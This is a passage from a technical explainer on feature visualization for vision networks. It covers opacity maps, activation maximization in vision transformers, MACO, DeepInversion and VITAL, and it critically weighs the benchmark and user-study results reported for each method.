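The image can also have an opacity α at each pixel, between 0 and 1. In *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, this shows which areas matter to the unit. Before each step, the method places the image I over a background B:

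O = αI + (1 − α)B

The background has to change at random each time. If it were always black, transparent areas would just be black, and the search would be equivalent to optimizing an ordinary image. Real photographs and several kinds of noise gave similar results as backgrounds, so the article uses smooth random noise.

Left alone, the search makes everything opaque, since that gives it full control over the network's input. The article therefore multiplies the activation a by one minus the average opacity m:

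a × (1 − m)

The objective is the activation multiplied by 1 − m, where m is the fraction of the image that is opaque. Making another small part opaque increases the objective only if the relative gain in activation is greater than the added area divided by 1 − m. When half the image is opaque, another 1% of the area has to raise the activation by more than 2%. If every part of the image contributed equally and the activation were proportional to the opaque area, the objective would be proportional to m(1 − m), which is largest at m = ½. Half the image would then be transparent even though it mattered as much as the rest, so transparent areas are not necessarily irrelevant to the unit.

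The same approach extends to objects that the network can't take as input. To optimize the surface pattern of a 3D model, *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* renders the model from a random angle at each step and backpropagates through the rendering to the texture. Optimizing a flat picture first and wrapping it around the model leaves seams and patterns of inconsistent size and orientation. Optimizing through the rendering avoids this, but the 3D shape is fixed in advance, so the object's outline isn't evidence of what the unit responds to.

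## Do these methods work on deep residual networks and vision transformers?

These methods work less well on deep residual networks and vision transformers than on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, the networks from 2012 to 2014 that produced most of the pictures discussed so far. A residual network such as ResNet-50 consists of blocks that add their output to their input, y = x + F(x), so information and gradients can bypass a block. Where the spatial resolution drops, the bypass usually applies a filter one position wide with a stride of 2. It reads only one position in four, so the gradient through the bypass is zero at the other three. This produces a more extreme version of the grid pattern that strides cause in older networks. Vision transformers have a different structure, which also changes what one can maximize.

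### From patches to tokens

A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into square patches. The widely used ViT-B/16 has patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so an image 224 pixels wide and high gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a linear layer turns into a vector of 768 entries called a token. The network then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that differs for each place in the grid. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the design, reports that nearby patches tend to have similar position embeddings. An extra token called CLS belongs to no patch and supplies the input for the final classification layer.

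The tokens pass through 12 blocks, each consisting of an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and a softmax turns the first token's scores into weights. That token then receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The feed-forward layer processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 entries to 3,072, applies GELU (a smooth version of the rule that sets negative sums to zero), and reduces the result back to 768. Both layers add their output to the token, as the blocks of a residual network do.

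In AlexNet, maximizing one neuron in an early layer changes only a small square of the image. In a vision transformer, attention can connect any two patches, so even a neuron in the first block can depend on every pixel. Maximizing that neuron at a single patch can therefore change the image outside that patch.

### Feed-forward neurons, keys, queries and values

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, tested which parts of a transformer give readable pictures. Their objective adds up one entry over all patches:

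a(x) = Σₚ h[p, i]

where p is the patch and i the entry. This is the transformer's version of a channel objective, and repeated patterns in the image need the same caution.

When Ghiasi and colleagues maximized entries of the keys, queries and values in ViT-B/16, high-frequency patterns dominated the pictures, and those from early layers looked no different from those from deep ones. Maximizing the 3,072 feed-forward neurons in each block, taken after the GELU, gave much clearer pictures. In a related network with larger patches, the pictures from these neurons progressed from edges and textures in early blocks to whole objects in late ones. They also obtained pictures from 38 other models, including several transformer variants.

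They attribute the difference to the number of entries. If a layer has to represent many more than 768 concepts with 768 entries, each entry must take part in several concepts, and its picture mixes them. With 3,072 neurons, fewer concepts have to share each neuron. Their failed examples fit this explanation. For the inputs of the attention layers, pictures were roughly interpretable in early layers but not in deeper ones, which presumably represent more concepts.

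But keys and queries could give poor pictures even if they had many more entries. Only their dot products affect the rest of the network, and rotating both vectors by the same angle leaves the dot product unchanged. For example, the query (3, 4) and the key (4, 3) have a dot product of 24. After a quarter turn they become (−4, 3) and (−3, 4), and the dot product is still 24. A network with rotated queries and keys would give exactly the same outputs, so a single entry of a key needn't mean anything. Feed-forward neurons can't be rotated freely in this way, because the GELU acts on each one separately. Since they are also more numerous, the comparison by Ghiasi and colleagues can't distinguish the two explanations.

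The GELU can also send gradient ascent in the wrong direction. Its output is lowest, at −0.17, when the weighted sum is about −0.75. Below that point, the output rises towards zero as the weighted sum falls, so gradient ascent moves the neuron further away from a strong response. Maximizing the weighted sum itself avoids this. Adding up the outputs from many patches probably helps too, as long as the weighted sum starts above −0.75 in some of them.

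In transformers trained as part of CLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions, Ghiasi and colleagues found neurons for more abstract categories. The synthetic image for one neuron in the tenth layer resembled skulls beside tombstones. The ImageNet photographs that activated it most also showed bloody weapons and zombies, so the researchers concluded that it responds to morbidity in general. Another neuron produced a disco ball, but its top photographs included loudspeakers and a record player. In both cases the synthetic image showed one example, and only the photographs revealed the broader category. A third neuron's synthetic image was misleading because it showed a crowd of people, whereas the photographs suggested that the neuron responds to many copies of any object. These interpretations rest on a handful of ImageNet photographs per neuron, and a different collection might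 suggest other categories.

### Does a patch keep its own information?

A picture for one patch position is useful only if the token at that position still describes that part of the image. Ghiasi and colleagues found that it usually does, even though attention lets every token mix with all the others. For example, maximizing the activation of one neuron in the fifth layer produced a picture of gravel. The photograph that activated this neuron most showed a lizard on a gravel road, and the neuron was active at the gravel patches but not at the lizard patches.

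In the last layer, by contrast, a neuron that responded to shopping carts was about equally active across the whole photograph. To test this further, Ghiasi and colleagues applied the final classification layer to single patch tokens, although it had been trained only on the CLS token. It classified 75.75% of the validation photographs correctly, averaged over patches, compared with 84.20% for the CLS token. Nearly every patch in the last layer therefore carries information about the whole image, so a picture optimized for one patch there is little evidence of what the network detects at that location.

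Later work suggests that the choice between maximizing a unit's activation at one patch and maximizing its sum over all patches depends on how the network was trained. *RADIO1D* (2026) compares DINOv3, which learns from images without labels, with SigLIP2, which learns from images and captions. DINOv3's patch tokens varied smoothly and followed the objects in the image. In SigLIP2, three patches at the same positions in every image summarized the whole image. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes earlier work which found that DINOv2 and CLIP develop tokens with unusually large values in areas with little content, such as plain background. A few such tokens could dominate a sum over all patches. It would be safer to check a unit's activation map on some photographs before choosing.

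Some units respond to a patch's position. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes early-layer features that detect vertical position, and later features that combine position with image content, such as one for background at the bottom of the image. Activation maximization can't show a pure position detector, because its response comes from the position embedding and hardly depends on the pixels. For a feature that responds to background at the bottom, random shifts and crops hide the position, so the visualization shows only the background.

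### Colour shifts and growing images

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues had already developed most of the transformations they used on transformers in *Plug-In Inversion* (2022), which generates images for classes. Its aim was a search that needs no penalties, because the best penalty strength differs from network to network. The search combines five techniques:

- Jitter shifts the image at random.
- ColorShift replaces the image with σx − μ, where σ and μ are random for each colour. The shift μ lies between −1 and 1, and σ changes the contrast by a factor between 0.37 and 2.72.
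- Ensembling averages the objective over up to 32 differently coloured copies at each step.
- Centering starts with a small patch in the middle and adds a border of noise at each stage.
- Zoom starts at low resolution and enlarges the image at each stage.

The method runs in seven stages of 400 steps each. The team tuned the settings on an ordinary ResNet-50 and then used them unchanged on dozens of other networks.

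Without ColorShift, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels left the images noisy when it was weak and blurry when it was strong. With ColorShift, the strength of the penalty hardly mattered, and the search worked even without one. The researchers suspect that unnatural colours force the search to include recognizable content, since it can no longer raise the score with the right colours alone. If so, the colours of the finished image are poor evidence about the network. For example, if a classifier identified ladybirds mainly by their red, the image would tend not to show this.

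ColorShift doesn't change the best pattern for a unit that computes a weighted sum, because averaging over σ and μ only multiplies the activation by 1.18. Neither does the random noise that *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* adds to every pixel and calls Gaussian smoothing, although it doesn't blur the image. The noise averages out in a weighted sum, so it can only affect nonlinear responses. Suppose a unit's response to one pixel is a bell-shaped peak. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 reduces a peak of width 0.1 to 20% of its height, but a peak of width 2 keeps 97%. The noise therefore weakens responses that depend on exact pixel values, whether the pattern is fine or coarse.

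In transformers, jitter also reduces grid patterns caused by the patches. The first layer processes each patch separately, so the gradient can jump at patch boundaries, which occur every 16 pixels. Ghiasi and colleagues shifted the image by up to 32 pixels in each direction. By the formula for averaging over shifts, this leaves less than 2% of a grid that repeats every 16 pixels, at least for a unit that responds linearly.

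*Plug-In Inversion* compares its method with a search that only penalizes large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels. Each method generated one image per class from a ViT with 32 × 32 pixel patches. Other classifiers recognized the intended class in 77.0% of the Plug-In images and 35.2% of those from the penalty-only search. The advantage disappeared with ResMLP, a network with neither convolutions nor attention, where the figures were 49.2% and 51.3%. The settings work on many architectures, but not equally well. Because the method uses centering, a centred object is not evidence about the network, as with the centre-biased searches described earlier.

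### When the 2017 recipe fails

The method from *Feature Visualization*, which uses scaled Fourier coefficients and random transformations, often produces images that people can't interpret when it is applied to ResNet50V2 and transformers. Fel and colleagues report that deeper networks need more and stronger transformations, and that for recent networks no number of transformations is enough. They suggest that slowing the growth of high frequencies isn't enough in very deep networks, which would explain the excess high-frequency energy in the ViT images described in the previous section.

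ViT-B/16 cuts the image into patches that don't overlap, so its first layer covers every pixel exactly once, and uneven coverage by strided filters can't explain the excess. Transformers also don't seem to depend on high frequencies when they classify photographs. When Ghiasi and colleagues filtered the high frequencies out of ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of residual networks fell sharply, but that of ViTs fell much less. This suggests that much of the fine detail in an optimized ViT image has little to do with how the network handles photographs. The experiment is close to the test proposed earlier for deciding whether removing the noise hides anything, but it measured the accuracy of the whole classifier, so a particular unit could still depend on fine texture.

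Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, are more positive about the Fourier approach. They optimized Fourier coefficients under random transformations for 1,000 steps, and the class images from ResNet50V2 and ViT-B/16 showed the red and black of a ladybird and the wings of a monarch butterfly. The two papers disagree less than it seems, because Zhu and Cangelosi judged a small number of classes by eye and also found the ViT images more abstract and diffuse than those from convolutional networks. They attribute this to attention, which combines information from the whole image. But the diffuse look could also come from an optimization method that suits one kind of network better than the other, and their experiments don't separate these causes.

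### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

Fel and colleagues' alternative, MACO (Magnitude Constrained Optimization), takes the strength of each wave out of the search. Any Fourier coefficient can be written as

z = r · e^(iφ)

where r is the wave's strength (its magnitude) and φ is its phase, which determines where its peaks lie. MACO sets every r to the average strength of that frequency in ImageNet photographs and keeps it there. Only the phases change:

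maximize over φ: the average of a(T(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)))) over random transformations T

Optimizing only the phase of each frequency, and not its strength, halves the number of variables. The idea comes from experiments on human vision, which found that people recognize objects mainly from phase. Pictures of a face and a car can have similar strengths at every frequency and differ mostly in how the waves line up.

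A unit that computes a weighted sum shows what the constraint does. Let Wf be the strength of frequency f in the unit's weights and θf its phase. Up to a constant, the activation is

a = Σf rf · Wf · cos(φf − θf)

which is largest when every phase matches that of the weights. The image therefore takes its phases from the unit and its strengths from photographs. Suppose the weights contain a fine wave ten times as strong as a coarse one, and the fine wave has 32 times the frequency. If only the image's length is limited, the best image has the same proportions as the weights, with ten times as much of the fine wave. In MACO's image the coarse wave is about 32 times stronger than the fine one, because the strengths follow the 1/f rule. The pattern is in the right place, but the picture doesn't reveal that the unit responds much more strongly to fine detail.

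If the unit doesn't respond to some frequency, Wf is zero and the phase keeps its random starting value. The wave still appears at full strength, because MACO can't leave any part of the spectrum empty. The picture for a unit that detects only fine stripes will therefore also include large, cloudy shapes unrelated to what the unit detects.

Each of MACO's 256 steps adds random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to every pixel, then crops the image to about 25% of its size on average and enlarges the crop to fill the network's input. Most of these crops miss any given object, so the activation stays high only if nearly every part of the image contains something that produces it. Repeated objects in a MACO image are therefore weak evidence that the network responds to repetition.

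Fel and colleagues add a transparency map to show which areas of the image matter. The search already computes the gradient with respect to each pixel in order to update the phases. MACO stores these gradients, averages their size over all the steps, and makes the areas with small averages transparent. This adds almost no computation, whereas the optimized opacity in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* needs its own objective. However, the map includes gradients from early steps, when the image was still mostly noise, so it shows where gradients were large during the search and not necessarily which parts of the finished image excite the unit.

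### Plausibility, FID and transferability

Fel and colleagues measured the results in three ways, using 500 class images for each network and method. One measure, plausibility, is the distance between a synthetic image's activations in the network's intermediate layers and those of the nearest ImageNet photograph of its class. Another, transferability, is the accuracy of six other classifiers on the synthetic images.

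FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two whole sets of images. Each image goes through Inception v3, a successor of GoogLeNet, and the activations of a late layer serve as its features. The calculation summarizes each set by the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With one feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If a feature has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in photographs, and 1.0 and 0.1 in synthetic images, the distance is 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40. A low FID requires both typical content and the right amount of variety. It says nothing about whether a particular image shows what a unit responds to.

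The table compares MACO with the Fourier method and with a search on pixels, both of which used the ten transformations from the Lucid library. FlexiViT is a transformer that accepts patches of different sizes. The last column averages the six accuracies. Fel and colleagues didn't report these accuracies for the search on pixels.

| Network | Method | Plausibility distance (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Accuracy of other classifiers |
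|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | MACO | 1473 | 230.68 | 81% |
| FlexiViT | Fourier | 1815 | 250.25 | 40% |
| FlexiViT | Pixels | 1866 | 247.12 | – |
| ViT | MACO | 1097 | 241.68 | 64% |
| ViT | Fourier | 1817 | 257.81 | 40% |
| ViT | Pixels | 1920 | 268.59 | – |
| ResNetV2 | MACO | 1248 | 312.66 | 91% |
| ResNetV2 | Fourier | 1837 | 318.15 | 38% |
| ResNetV2 | Pixels | 1933 | 346.41 | – |

MACO scores best on every measure, but its advantage varies a lot. On ResNetV2, it more than doubles the accuracy of other classifiers but improves FID by only 2%. All the FID values are very high. The images that Santurkar and colleagues made with a robust ResNet-50 scored 36.0, although the comparison is rough because FID depends on the number of images. MACO's images are more realistic than those of the Fourier method but still far from photographs.

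Transferability is an imperfect measure of faithfulness because a network may have learned an unusual shortcut for a class. A faithful picture would show that shortcut, and other classifiers might not assign the picture to that class. High transferability shows that a picture contains features that many networks use to identify the class.

An ablation on FlexiViT removed MACO's components one after another. Its plausibility scores are on a different scale from those above.

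| Version | Plausibility distance | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without transparency | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Removing the crops and then the noise more than doubles the class logit but makes the images less realistic, even though every image has the same natural spectrum.

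The ablation also casts some doubt on the explanation for MACO's success. Without crops and noise, MACO has a worse FID than the Fourier method without transformations, though a slightly better plausibility score. The natural spectrum alone evidently doesn't make the images realistic, and the largest single improvement in FID, 91 points, comes from adding crops. Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO benefits more from transformations than the Fourier method does, but they used different transformations for the two methods. Running the Fourier method with MACO's crops and noise would show how much of the difference comes from the fixed strengths.

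### Do the pictures help people predict the network?

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the pictures help people predict what activates a class output. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that would activate the output more. One square covered the area whose removal lowered the activation most. The other covered a different object or another part of the same object. The test used 19 classes, including broccoli, obelisk and peacock, and three networks (VGG16, ResNet-50 and a ViT). The analysis included 174 people, each of whom saw either no pictures or pictures from one of three methods, which were the Fourier method, MACO with transparency and MACO without it.

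Both MACO groups did better than the Fourier group and the group without pictures. Compared with no pictures, MACO without transparency multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5, and MACO with transparency doubled them. Someone who would be right half the time without pictures would be right 72% of the time with MACO without transparency and 67% of the time with transparency. The transparency map didn't help significantly, and the estimate was slightly lower with it.

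Results with the Fourier method's pictures didn't differ significantly from results with no pictures. The estimated effect was positive, at about 1.3 times the odds, and was twice its standard error before correction for multiple comparisons. The study therefore leaves open whether these pictures help a little or not at all.

The ViT was the hardest network to predict. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.6 times higher for ResNet-50 and 1.4 times higher for VGG16. Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO still helps with deeper models, but they assumed the same benefit for all three networks in their statistical model. A version that allowed the benefit to differ fitted almost as well. The result is therefore good evidence that MACO helps on average, but weaker evidence that it helps with transformers.

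All the units were class outputs, and participants weren't told the class. They could have chosen the copy with visible broccoli just by recognizing broccoli in the picture. This test can't establish that MACO explains hidden neurons, which often have no name, or that it reveals details a person wouldn't guess from the class name.

Fel and colleagues warn that a realistic picture isn't necessarily a good explanation. A network may rely on a spurious feature that requires an unnatural spectrum. For example, if all the training pictures of one class carried the same faint striped watermark, the class output might respond strongly to stripes at that spacing. The Fourier method could fill the image with these stripes, but MACO limits that frequency to its strength in an average photograph, so the watermark could be invisible in the picture even though it determines the network's answer.

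### DINO, CLIP and other large encoders

Many large vision networks are now encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers for other systems to use and have no class outputs to maximize. For CLIP, one can maximize the match with a text instead. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) starts from noise and maximizes

cos(V(T(x)), t)

plus regularizers, where V(T(x)) is CLIP's vector for the randomly transformed image, t is its vector for the text, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The prompts can describe whole scenes, such as an astronaut finding an artifact on an alien planet.

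Many images match a text equally well, and most of them look like noise. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) ran a similar search and got mainly noise from ordinary CLIP models, but clearly recognizable content from CLIP models trained to resist small changes. Averaging over many transformed copies gave meaningful images with ordinary CLIP too, though the images from robust CLIP were better. The effect of robust training on ResNet-50 therefore seems to extend to networks trained with captions.

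Attention compares every token with every other, so halving the number of patches cuts these comparisons to a quarter. Some methods therefore drop patches to save computation, which can change the picture. *Sparse Model Inversion* (2025) gradually stops optimizing patches that seem uninformative, leaving the object on an empty background. This suits the method's main purpose, producing training images, but it doesn't show that the network ignores backgrounds. Ghiasi and colleagues noticed unusually detailed backgrounds in their ViT pictures and then tested real photographs with the main object covered. ViT-B/16 still had the right class among its top five for about 32% of them, compared with 19% for ResNet-50. *Patch Rebirth* (Heo, 2025) also disputes that the dropped patches are unimportant, because even randomly chosen patches acquired useful information when optimization continued.

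How a network was trained affects what its layers show. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) looked at the photographs that most activate neurons in different layers. In DINOv2, neurons in the middle layers already responded most to complex images. In MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches, some neurons in the last layer still responded most to simple textures. The progression from edges to objects that Ghiasi and colleagues saw is therefore more pronounced in some transformers than in others.

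Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used MACO in a much larger study of six transformers, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They trained sparse autoencoders on each network's final patch tokens, which for most networks turned 768 entries into 7,680 features. Participants saw a MACO image of a feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps of where it was active. They then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score was 86 for a ViT-B trained on labels, about 80 for CLIP and DINOv3, and 71 for DINOv2 and SigLIP.

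People could locate many of the autoencoder's features well, which supports the idea that single entries are poor targets, rather than the idea that 768 entries are too few for readable features. The results don't show how much the MACO images contributed, because every participant also had the photographs and heatmaps. Participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features but worst at locating them, so a picture that seems clear can still be misunderstood. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, count MACO among the methods whose regularization leaves artifacts, and propose sampling images for DINOv3 features with a diffusion model instead.

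## Can the activation statistics of real photographs guide the image?

MACO takes the average strength of each frequency from photographs and applies it to the pixels. One can also measure the average and spread of each channel's activations when the network processes photographs. The search then looks for an image whose activations are distributed as in real images, rather than one that produces the largest activation. An image filled with copies of an eye scores poorly, because it activates an eye detector at far more positions than a photograph does. Unlike feature inversion, this approach doesn't require the activations at each position to match those of one photograph, so the layout can differ.

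### Means and variances stored in the network

Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalization layers, which subtract each channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation. During training, each layer calculates both over the current batch of photographs and keeps running averages of the mean and variance for later use. A trained ResNet-50 therefore contains a rough record of how its channels responded to the training set.

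Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, used this record in a method called DeepInversion. It generates a batch of images at once and minimizes their classification error, the usual penalties on pixel size and neighbouring differences, and the term

Σₗ (‖μₗ − μ̂ₗ‖ + ‖σₗ² − σ̂ₗ²‖)

where μₗ and σₗ² list the channel means and variances that the synthetic batch produces in layer l, and μ̂ₗ and σ̂ₗ² are the stored values. The class objective is still there, and the statistics act as a regularizer.

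Yin and colleagues wanted to train new networks without access to the original photographs. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on 140,000 synthetic images reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 77.26% for the network that the images came from. Four other classifiers recognized between 80% and 94% of the images generated from a ResNet-50, but only 7% to 28% of those generated without the statistics.

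Yin and colleagues assume that a channel's activations follow a Gaussian distribution, because only then do a mean and a variance describe them completely. Suppose a channel has ten positions. If one is at 10 and the others are at 0, the mean is 1 and the variance is 9. The mean and variance are the same if five are at 4 and five are at −2. The first case could be a single object and the second a pattern repeated over half the image, but this term has the same value for both.

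The stored values also describe all the classes together. A fur detector has a certain average activation over ImageNet, and a single picture of a volcano could match that average only by including some fur. In a large batch with many classes, the animal pictures can supply the fur. This may be why the method depends on batch size. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, found that CLIP assigned 29.90% of DeepInversion's ResNet-50 images to the right class with a batch size of 64, but only 4.73% with a batch size of one.

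Yin and colleagues noticed that their images had similar colours and simplified backgrounds. They suggest that the classifier may keep only the information needed to tell classes apart, or that the images may look alike because they all start from the same kind of noise. The style also changed with their optimization settings, so at least part of it comes from the method.

Standard vision transformers use layer normalization, which calculates a new mean and variance from each token and stores neither, so DeepInversion's term has no stored statistics to match. Ghiasi and colleagues point out that this restriction also affects some convolutional networks. *InvCoSS* (2025), a method for generating medical images from transformers, instead runs the trained network over its whole dataset once and records the statistics of each block. This requires the real images, so it loses DeepInversion's main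 advantage. People who visualize units usually have photographs anyway, and can choose which ones to measure.

### VITAL: matching whole distributions

VITAL optimizes an image so that its activations, in layers before the unit's own, have the same distribution as those of a set of reference images. It does not maximize the unit's activation. For a class, the references are 50 random training photographs with that label. For a hidden unit, Görgün and colleagues cut the training photographs into patches, rank the patches by the unit's average activation, and keep the top 50 that come from different photographs.

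The comparison, called sort-matching, treats each channel separately. Suppose a channel has three positions, with activations z = (3, 1, 2) in the synthetic image and (10, 30, 20) in the reference.

1. Sort the reference values, which gives 10, 20, 30.
2. Rank the synthetic values. The first is the largest, the second the smallest, and the third lies in between.
3. Give each position the reference value of the same rank. The target is (30, 10, 20).
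4. Calculate the mean squared error, ((3 − 30)² + (1 − 10)² + (2 − 20)²)/3 = (729 + 81 + 324)/3 = 378.

Each step treats the target as fixed, so the gradient with respect to z is ⅔(z − target) = (−18, −6, −12). Gradient descent raises all three activations, the first one fastest, and backpropagation passes the gradient on to the pixels. With several references, the method sorts each one and averages them rank by rank. If a second reference were (0, 60, 0), the average would be (5, 10, 45), which matches neither image's distribution.

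Sort-matching distinguishes the two ten-position cases that DeepInversion does not. If a channel is active at only a few positions in the references, every extra copy of its pattern in the image raises the error, so repetition remains only if the references also contain it.

The matching doesn't constrain where in a channel the values occur. A synthetic channel with values (30, 10, 20) would have no error even though the reference has its largest value in a different position. Matching within one layer also doesn't require two channels to be active in the same place. An eye detector and a nose detector can each have the right distribution while the noses lie far from the eyes, and this mistake can produce an error only in a later layer that covers both. Görgün and colleagues describe failures consistent with this. They blame the matching for the unrealistic structure of their Persian cat,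 and they add in their conference slides that the pictures sometimes lack spatial coherence, particularly for non-rigid objects.

The choice of layers to match also affects the picture. In ResNet-50, matching only the first block gave colours and textures, while later blocks added shape and more high-frequency noise. The first and last blocks were enough for good pictures, but the main experiments used five blocks. For class images, the last block has 100 times the weight of the others in DenseNet121 and a tenth of their weight in ViT-L-32, so some tuning by hand is still needed. Jitter and small penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels can remove more noise. VITAL also uses a transparency map like MACO's.

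### Weighting by relevance

A hidden unit that detects ears may be most active in photographs of animals on grass. Matching all the activations would then reproduce the grass. For hidden units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score and matches the products.

The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts at the unit and divides its activation among the inputs according to how much each contributed. For the unit 3x₁ + 4x₂ and the image (1, 0.5), the contributions are 3 and 2, so the first pixel receives 60% of the relevance. If a grass channel has an activation of 8 and a relevance of 0 for the ear detector, the product of the two is 0, so drawing grass does not help the search. For an ear channel with an activation of 5 and a relevance of 0.6, the product is 3.

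### The benchmark

Görgün and colleagues used each method to make three images per ImageNet class. They then checked whether the network under study and CLIP each classified the images correctly. CLIP's prediction was the class whose name best matched the image when inserted into 80 phrases such as "a photo of a ...".

| Network | Images | Accuracy of the network itself | FID (lower is better) | CLIP accuracy |
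|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | VITAL | 99.90% | 58.79 | 66.62% |
| ResNet-50 | MACO | 29.43% | 360.74 | 12.87% |
| ResNet-50 | Fourier | 21.30% | 422.44 | 6.73% |
| ResNet-50 | Real photographs | – | – | 69.11% |
| ViT-L-16 | VITAL | 99.80% | 128.02 | 68.17% |
| ViT-L-16 | MACO | 44.33% | 371.54 | 3.93% |
| ViT-L-16 | Fourier | 25.30% | 447.56 | 1.67% |
| ViT-L-16 | Real photographs | – | – | 64.78% |

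The FID values use features from the layer before ResNet-50's logits, so they aren't comparable with those in the previous section. They are also weak evidence of realism for images made from ResNet-50, because VITAL matches the activations of that model's last block and FID compares averages of the same activations. The ViT-L-16 comparison is fairer because ResNet-50 played no part in making those images, and there VITAL's FID is still about a third of MACO's.

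CLIP provides an independent test for both networks, and VITAL's lead on it is too large to dismiss. But CLIP recognized the ViT-L-16 images slightly more often than real photographs, so its score must measure how typical an image is of its class rather than how realistic it is. Görgün and colleagues say the images aren't photorealistic and sometimes resemble paintings by Manet.

The baselines look surprisingly weak. MACO raises the class logit directly, yet ResNet-50 recognized only 29.43% of the images it produced. In the MACO paper, other classifiers recognized 91% of the images made from a ResNetV2. The networks differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that MACO may not have performed as well as it can in this benchmark.

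### What people made of the pictures

The user study had 58 volunteers and three tasks:

- Given a class name and pictures from several methods, rate from 1 to 5 how well each picture fits the name.
- Given image crops that strongly activate a hidden unit, rate in the same way how well VITAL's and MACO's pictures fit them.
- Given only a picture of a class, describe it in a word or short phrase. A text encoder then compared the description with the class name.

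Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL did best in all three tasks. It received about ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as the other methods in the first two, and its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher in the third. The third task is the most convincing evidence that the pictures are recognizable, because participants weren't told what to look for. The second is close to circular, because VITAL builds its pictures to match top-activating crops and participants rated how well the pictures matched them.

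A smaller study with 42 people tested whether a picture helps someone predict the network's behavior, which none of these tasks measures. It used the test from the previous section, in which parts of a photograph are covered. For nine hidden units of ResNet-50, people were right 95.24% of the time with VITAL, 88.89% with MACO and 87.30% with the Fourier method. For four class outputs, VITAL and DeepInversion both reached 100%, MACO 92.86% and the Fourier method 90.48%. These differences are much smaller than the differences in ratings. The percentages for hidden units are consistent with 126 answers per method, in which case VITAL's lead over MACO would be eight answers.

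### Does the picture come from the network or from the references?

In the benchmark, *VITAL* makes its class pictures without using the class unit's own weights in the loss, because it matches activations without relevance scores and only in layers before the output. If someone exchanged the weights of the "tiger" and "volcano" outputs, the procedure would still use the same photographs, match the same activations, and produce the same picture of a tiger. The project page nonetheless presents a class picture as what the network "sees" when it thinks of that class.

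Matching can also copy the look of the reference photographs into the image. Sort-matching comes from style transfer, where copying the look of a reference is the goal. *In the light of feature distributions* (Kalischek, Wegner and Schindler, 2021) describes style transfer as reproducing the distribution of a picture's features in a convolutional network. Zhou and colleagues count VITAL among the activation maximization methods and object that the pictures these methods produce mix what a feature means with the effects of the regularizer. VITAL doesn't maximize an activation, but the objection applies to it more strongly because matching photographs is its main objective. Zhou and colleagues didn't test VITAL, so their experiments don't show how large the effect is.

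When Görgün and colleagues raised the number of reference photographs for ResNet-50 from 5 to 50, CLIP's accuracy on the generated images rose from 57.60% to 66.62%. Using 100 gave no further gain. With photographs from outside the training set, the accuracy was 61.63%. The generated images are therefore unlikely to be copies of a few photographs, or to depend on images the network has memorized. But all these references show the right class, so neither result separates the network's contribution from that of the class as a whole.

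Their corruption test is more revealing. They mixed images from other classes into the references and kept the network fixed.

| Foreign images | CLIP accuracy | Accuracy of ResNet-50 itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.62% | 99.90% |
| 5 | 61.03% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 56.20% | 99.83% |
| 20 | 47.30% | 99.93% |

Görgün and colleagues stress that the pictures remain more stable than those of earlier methods, but their figures also support the objection. ResNet-50 assigned practically all the images to the class at every level of corruption, while CLIP recognized fewer as corruption increased. Changing the references can thus alter much of what makes a picture recognizable without affecting whether the network assigns it to the class. When the references were random photographs unrelated to the class or unit, the pictures became incoherent.

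The images depend partly on the network. The same kind of class references gave 68.17% CLIP accuracy with ViT-L-16 but 55.97% with ViT-L-32, whose pictures of scorpions and water snakes were hard to make out. Some of that difference may come from the hand-set block weights.

Relevance weighting is the better reply because it brings the target unit's connections into the loss. Görgün and colleagues also tried it on class outputs. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the weighted picture kept the cap and the colour of the spore print but lost the stem. They describe this as a trade-off between a picture that people understand and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning. The benchmark and the class tasks in the user study tested the unweighted version, which by this account is less faithful.

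For hidden units, where VITAL does use the weighting, the VITAL paper measured whether the pictures activate the unit. Over 90 units of ResNet-50, the chance that a synthetic image activated the unit more than a photograph drawn from its top 50 was about 56% for VITAL, 26% for MACO and 31% for the Fourier method. VITAL's pictures evidently contain something these units respond to. However, a copy of one of the top photographs would score about 50%, so the test can't show that a picture leaves out things that merely appear alongside what activates the unit.

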